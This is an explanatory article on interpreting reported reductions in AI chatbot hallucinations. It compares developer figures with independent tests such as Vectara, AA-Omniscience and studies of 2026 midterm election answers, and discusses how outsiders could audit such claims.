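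Aigazine says GPT-5.2 hallucinates roughly 30 to 40 percent less. Four reductions can be calculated from its figures, but only one is in that range, the 34% fall in answers with a major error since GPT-5.1. The others are 47% for wrong claims since GPT-5.1, and 27% and 21% for the two measures since GPT-5.

Headlines also tend to leave out which prompts the developer tested. *GPT-6 Sol vient de sortir* (Rakt, 2026) announces in its full headline that ChatGPT's new AI makes half as many errors and costs half as much. The price applies to every use of the model, but OpenAI measured the error rate only on its test prompts, so a reader can't assume that errors also halved for recipes, homework and travel plans.

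### What other developers publish

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has also tested on production prompts. When it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.22% on a sample of real information-seeking questions, down from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast. That is a relative reduction of 65% and an absolute reduction of about 8 percentage points. On FActScore's biographies, the rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%.

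Publishing both absolute rates lets readers calculate the reduction, but not rank xAI against OpenAI, because each company chose its own prompts and graders. OpenAI's reported rates for GPT-5 Thinking changed so much between two of its own cards that a gap of a few points between companies is weak evidence of a real difference.

Google and Anthropic have relied more on sets of short factual questions. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions correctly in SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. That score doesn't show how many of the other 27.9% the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer. Anthropic's system cards have reported wrong answers separately from cases where the model declined because it was unsure, which is more informative. But neither format shows how often a model makes a mistake in a long answer to a real user.

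### Questions to ask, applied to GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026, a week after GPT-6 Sol. Schenck reports that the share of lower-effort answers with factual errors fell from 11.4% to 7.7%. These questions help to interpret that result, and would apply equally to any other announcement:

- **Which models and settings did the developer compare?** OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6 Sol at lower effort. The reduction at higher effort could be smaller, since OpenAI found that the earlier GPT-6 models improved most at very low settings.
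- **What is the rate a share of?** It is the share of answers with factual errors, and Schenck gives no separate figure for serious ones.
- **What are the absolute rates?** The fall from 11.4% to 7.7% means about one fewer faulty answer in every 27.
- **Which prompts did the developer use?** Schenck does not name them. If they were user-flagged or otherwise difficult, both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.
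- **How many prompts were there?** Schenck doesn't report this either. With 500 different prompts for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about zero to 54%. With 5,000 it would be 24% to 40%.
- **Did the answers become shorter, or did the model abstain more?** A cut of about a third in the number of claims could produce most of this reduction by itself. The previous model's answers to health questions had already become 45% shorter, so this is worth checking.
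- **Could both models search the web, and did the same grader judge both?** If either differed, the reduction may not reflect a better model. The factuality section of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* is the first place to look for these details.
- **Does the result apply to the product the reader uses?** At launch, GPT-6.1 Sol was available in ChatGPT Work and Codex but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Someone who used only those would have seen no reduction at all.

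## What independent tests measure, and whether they agree with developers

OpenAI chose the prompts, the grader and the baseline for almost all of its published reductions in hallucination. An outside test can confirm such a reduction only if it counts a similar kind of error on similar prompts. The two best-known public leaderboards do not. Vectara's leaderboard checks summaries of a supplied text, while AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, consists of hard questions that can be answered in a few words. Tests on election questions are closer to what people ask a chat assistant.

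### Vectara's test of summaries

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's documents, gives each model an article and asks for a short summary based only on it. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate but reports how often each model produced a summary, so readers can see whether a model declined the difficult articles.

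The test measures whether a summary is faithful to the article, not whether it is true. A summary can therefore pass even if it repeats an error from the article, but adding a correct date that the article doesn't give breaks the rules.

In August 2025, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported Vectara's hallucination rates as 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, a relative reduction of 6%. OpenAI had just reported larger reductions for gpt-5-main relative to GPT-4o, with a 26% lower claim error rate and 44% fewer answers containing a major error.

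Both results can be true because the tasks need different abilities. A model answering a ChatGPT user has to remember facts or find them on the web, so it makes fewer errors if it knows more or searches better. A model summarizing an article is given every fact it needs and only has to avoid distorting those facts or adding others. GPT-4o was already good at this with short articles, which left little room for improvement.

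The test was also too small to detect much. Vectara used about 1,000 articles at the time, so the two models differed by roughly one summary. Even if GPT-5 had cut these errors by 44%, reliably detecting that would have taken roughly 2,000 to 4,000 articles, depending on how often both models failed on the same ones. The error rates were also so low that if HHEM wrongly flagged just 1% of faithful summaries, most of the 1.4% would be false alarms.

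Vectara replaced the articles in late 2025 because the top models' scores had become too close together. The new set has more than 7,700 articles. About half are complex, such as passages from technical manuals, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words). GPT-5's rate on the new set is above 10%, at least seven times its old rate. The model hadn't changed, so the rise isn't evidence that GPT-5 became less reliable.

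The new results also show that a more capable model isn't necessarily more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, while the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 7% by July 2026. That is at least 30% lower than GPT-5's rate, so Vectara's test now shows an improvement in OpenAI's models.

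### How AA-Omniscience calculates its rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model remembers, originally with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tried them on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. The models can't search the web. The team instructs them to give just the answer and tells them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

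A language model then compares each response with the reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four categories, then:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

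The formula leaves out correct answers. The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to give the right one.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Here are both figures for three invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
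|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Partially correct | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Net score | 10 | 30 | 70 |

Model B answers no more questions correctly than Model A, but its hallucination rate is half as high because it abstains more often. Model C gives half as many wrong answers as Model B but has a higher hallucination rate.

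The same thing happens with real models. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57% (12% out of the 21% it didn't answer correctly). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so its low rate must come mostly from declining to guess.

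### Why 4.2% is not an error rate for answers

Voss gives the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon as 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. This is a share of the questions that Carbon did not get right, which make up at most 55% of the total. Carbon was therefore wrong on at most 2.3% of all the questions.

Each response in this test contains a single claim, so an any-error rate would be the share of all responses that are wrong, and a claim error rate would be the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Neither can be worked out from the 4.2% without knowing how many questions the model got right:

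| If Carbon's accuracy is | Wrong, of all responses | Wrong, of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The last column assumes that no answers were partially correct. Even if the exact accuracy were known, these figures would apply only to difficult one-line questions answered without web search. They would not show how often Carbon makes a mistake when a user asks it to plan a trip or explain a contract.

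In a spring 2026 version of the same benchmark's results from Artificial Analysis, a Grok 4.20 model has a hallucination rate of 22%, which is again a share of the questions the model didn't get right. Voss treats the figure as a share of all the questions, writing that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of them. If Grok answered half of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to 11% of the total.

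### OpenAI's models on AA-Omniscience

OpenAI's newer models have not always done better on this measure. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 and described GPT-5.1 as well calibrated, meaning it was fairly good at recognizing what it didn't know. But Developments Today's *A stronger model with an old problem still attached* gives 86% for GPT-5.5, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 92%. OpenAI reported fewer factual errors over the same period.

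Much of this conflict comes from the denominator, since the hallucination rate counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 57%. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%), and GPT-5.5 on about 37% (86% of 43%). GPT-5.5 therefore gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers, even though its hallucination rate was higher because it was slightly more likely to guess when it didn't have the answer.

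In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum reasoning effort, the rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, a relative reduction of 45%, slightly less than half. Accuracy rose by four percentage points, so Astra did not lower its rate by giving fewer correct answers.

Most of the change still came from how the model handled questions it couldn't answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get a question right, it abstained or gave a partial answer 8% of the time, while Astra did so 49% of the time. If accuracy rose from 55% to 59%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 41% of all questions to 21%. This helps users, because "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer, but only four points of the 20-point fall could have come from questions Astra newly got right.

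Other developers have made similar improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Training can apparently change how often a model guesses much faster than it can add knowledge.

Figures from before and after October 2026 come from different versions of the test, so Astra's 51% can't be compared with Carbon's 4.2%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has only 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers.

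### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers took common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them word for word into each tool. By late October they had collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the findings for NPR the day before the elections.

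In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The first figure is close to an any-error rate and the second to a serious-error rate, with "serious" clearly defined by what would happen to someone who relied on the answer. By that definition, about four in ten of the faulty answers were serious.

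Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Gardner reports about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT on these questions. If each of the seven tools answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. People also don't use the seven tools equally, so the overall 13.9% isn't the error rate a typical voter would encounter.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, Anthropic said IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, but the summary includes no figures to support this.

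Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a chat product adds instructions and safeguards that the bare model lacks. IFPG's comparison is the right way to test it, but it was internal, so readers can't judge how similar the responses were. The instructions and safeguards would also need to have a very large effect to bring a rate of one in three down to ChatGPT's one in ten.

The prompts are only partly realistic, because real people type them into a search box, and a chat user might give more detail, such as a home county or a recent move. For the same voting questions, 32% of responses in Spanish and 14% in English were a refusal, an error message or no answer. If IFPG counted these as answers, they lower the error rate.

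Other tests of election answers in 2026 produced very different numbers. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a May study by the company Forum AI that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

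These studies don't contradict each other. An incomplete answer may contain no false claim, and a voter guide covering a dozen candidates has many more chances to be wrong than a reply giving one deadline. The 48% is also a maximum rather than an average. Depending on the study, the figure for how often chatbots get elections wrong could be anywhere from 6% to 48%.

### Material errors in legal and medical work

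Harvey LAB-AA comes closest to grading severity among the tests that Artificial Analysis runs. It uses 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. Models must write the kind of documents a lawyer would. Three judges check each document against a list of criteria, and the test also compares it with the source documents. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a "material" hallucination.

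This rule prevents a good argument from making up for an invented fact, but the headline score isn't a serious-error rate. Suppose one model meets all the criteria on 40 of 100 tasks but has a material hallucination in ten of those 40, and another meets them on 30 with no hallucinations. Both score 30%. A law firm would prefer the second model, because a false statement in a complete document is harder to catch than an obvious gap. Publishing the share of documents with a material hallucination beside the score would show the difference.

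Artificial Analysis also runs a medical test, MLCR-AA, in which models answer 60 questions about long patient records. An answer passes if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. The test catches omissions, but it doesn't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. The clinical test by Wu and colleagues scores errors by their potential for harm, so it is still the better guide to severity in medicine.

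Court records provide another kind of outside evidence. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. Invented citations still reach judges, but we can't tell from these cases whether models invent them more often, because there is no matching count of how often lawyers use AI. Many more lawyers may be using it, courts may be checking more carefully, and some of the filings probably came from older models.

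### Where the results agree and disagree

For three pairs of OpenAI models, there is both a result from OpenAI and one from an outside test:

| New model and baseline | OpenAI's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Wrong claims down 26%, answers with a major error down 44% | Unfaithful summaries down 6% (Vectara), too small to distinguish from chance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-5.5 | "Slightly fewer" factual errors on user-flagged conversations | Hallucination rate up from 86% to 92% (Artificial Analysis) |
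| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" factual errors on user-flagged conversations | Hallucination rate down from 92% to 51% (Artificial Analysis) |

The independent and developer results for Astra clearly agree in direction. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol may be consistent too, despite appearing to conflict. If Sol answered more than about 60% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5 despite its higher hallucination rate.

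The sizes are much harder to compare, partly because OpenAI changed its own figure for Astra. Fortune (2026) used archived copies of the launch page to show that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% at first and 2% about three hours later. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision, so Astra's reduction relative to GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 66% to 79%. OpenAI kept changing the metric afterward. It said the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Astra's original 4.2% matches Gemini 4 Carbon's rate only by coincidence.

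A 45% reduction in an outside test neither confirms nor refutes a developer's figure of 79%. Astra could have become much better both at declining obscure questions and at searching the web for answers to ordinary ones, but by different amounts. The outside evidence supports the weaker conclusion that Astra gives fewer wrong answers than its predecessor on at least one set of questions that OpenAI didn't choose.

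In both Vectara's test and AA-Omniscience, the model also replies only once to each prompt, so neither measures whether it repeats its own mistake later in a conversation or gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

### What outsiders cannot check

Suppose a developer reports that its model's serious-error rate fell by half, from 8% to 4%, but doesn't publish the prompts. A university team that wants to reproduce the result has to write its own. If the team finds that the rate fell by only a tenth, the developer can reply that the questions were different, and nobody can check whether that explains the gap.

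If an independent team has the prompts but not the grader, it can collect answers but can't tell whether the developer's grader missed errors or flagged correct statements. If it has both but no severity rubric, it can check how many answers contain an error but has to guess which errors the developer called serious. The team can measure a reduction only if the old model is still available to compare with the new one.

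Only the developer has some of the data on real use. IFPG could measure how often Claude got a voting question wrong, but not how many people asked one. In response to NPR's separate test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates, Anthropic said that requests for advice on who or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Outsiders cannot check that figure or produce a similar one for questions about registration deadlines.

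Researchers who study political information face the same problem. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening*, a background paper for researchers, argues that automated monitoring must mirror real human interactions to produce meaningful results, and calls for large studies of how people use these models. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that policymakers and the public need ongoing monitoring to understand how AI systems affect politics. A single test soon goes out of date because developers replace their models every few months.

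### Checking results on private conversations

Developers have a good reason not to publish the conversations they test on. People tell chat assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and deleting names doesn't always hide who they are. A question that mentions a rare disease, a small town and a job at the local school may identify someone to their neighbors. A user who let the company use a conversation to improve its models didn't necessarily agree to let strangers read it.

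Publishing the prompts could also spoil the test, because developers might train on them. Jackson and colleagues give this reason for releasing only 10% of the original AA-Omniscience questions.

Privacy explains only part of what developers withhold. The severity rubric, the grader's instructions, the number of prompts and the rate at which people agree with the grader contain no information about users. OpenAI published its full grading instructions for public prompts in the GPT-5 card, so it could also publish the instructions for production prompts.

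For the conversations themselves, one solution is for outside researchers to work on the developer's computers, run both models on a random sample, and take away only the counts. The researchers should draw the sample themselves, because a developer could leave out the prompts on which its new model does badly. They would also need to know which conversations the company's logs exclude, such as those of business customers.

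A large developer could afford such an audit. To confirm a fall in the any-error rate from 11.4% to 7.7%, as reported for GPT-6.1 Sol, auditors would need about 1,000 answers from each model if the two models were given different prompts. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for three human checks. At that rate, with seven claims per answer, the checking would cost roughly $100,000. Giving both models the same prompts, or using a language model for most of the checking, would reduce the cost.

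A developer could instead publish paraphrased conversations, changing the name, town and employer in each but keeping the factual question. However, rewriting may change the difficulty. If a question about a village's bus timetable becomes one about London's, the model is much more likely to get it right.

The developer can check for this by running many models on both the originals and the paraphrases and publishing how closely the results match. Artificial Analysis does something similar for its public and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so it is reasonable to treat the public questions as a stand-in for the private ones, at least for overall scores.

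A third option, which needs no private data, is for the developer to run its models on conversations that are already public, such as those in WildChat, and release every answer with the grader's verdict on each claim and the severity assigned to each error. The error rates wouldn't describe current ChatGPT use, because the conversations are old. But outsiders could recheck the verdicts by hand and measure how often the grader misses an error, flags a correct claim or rates a serious error as minor.
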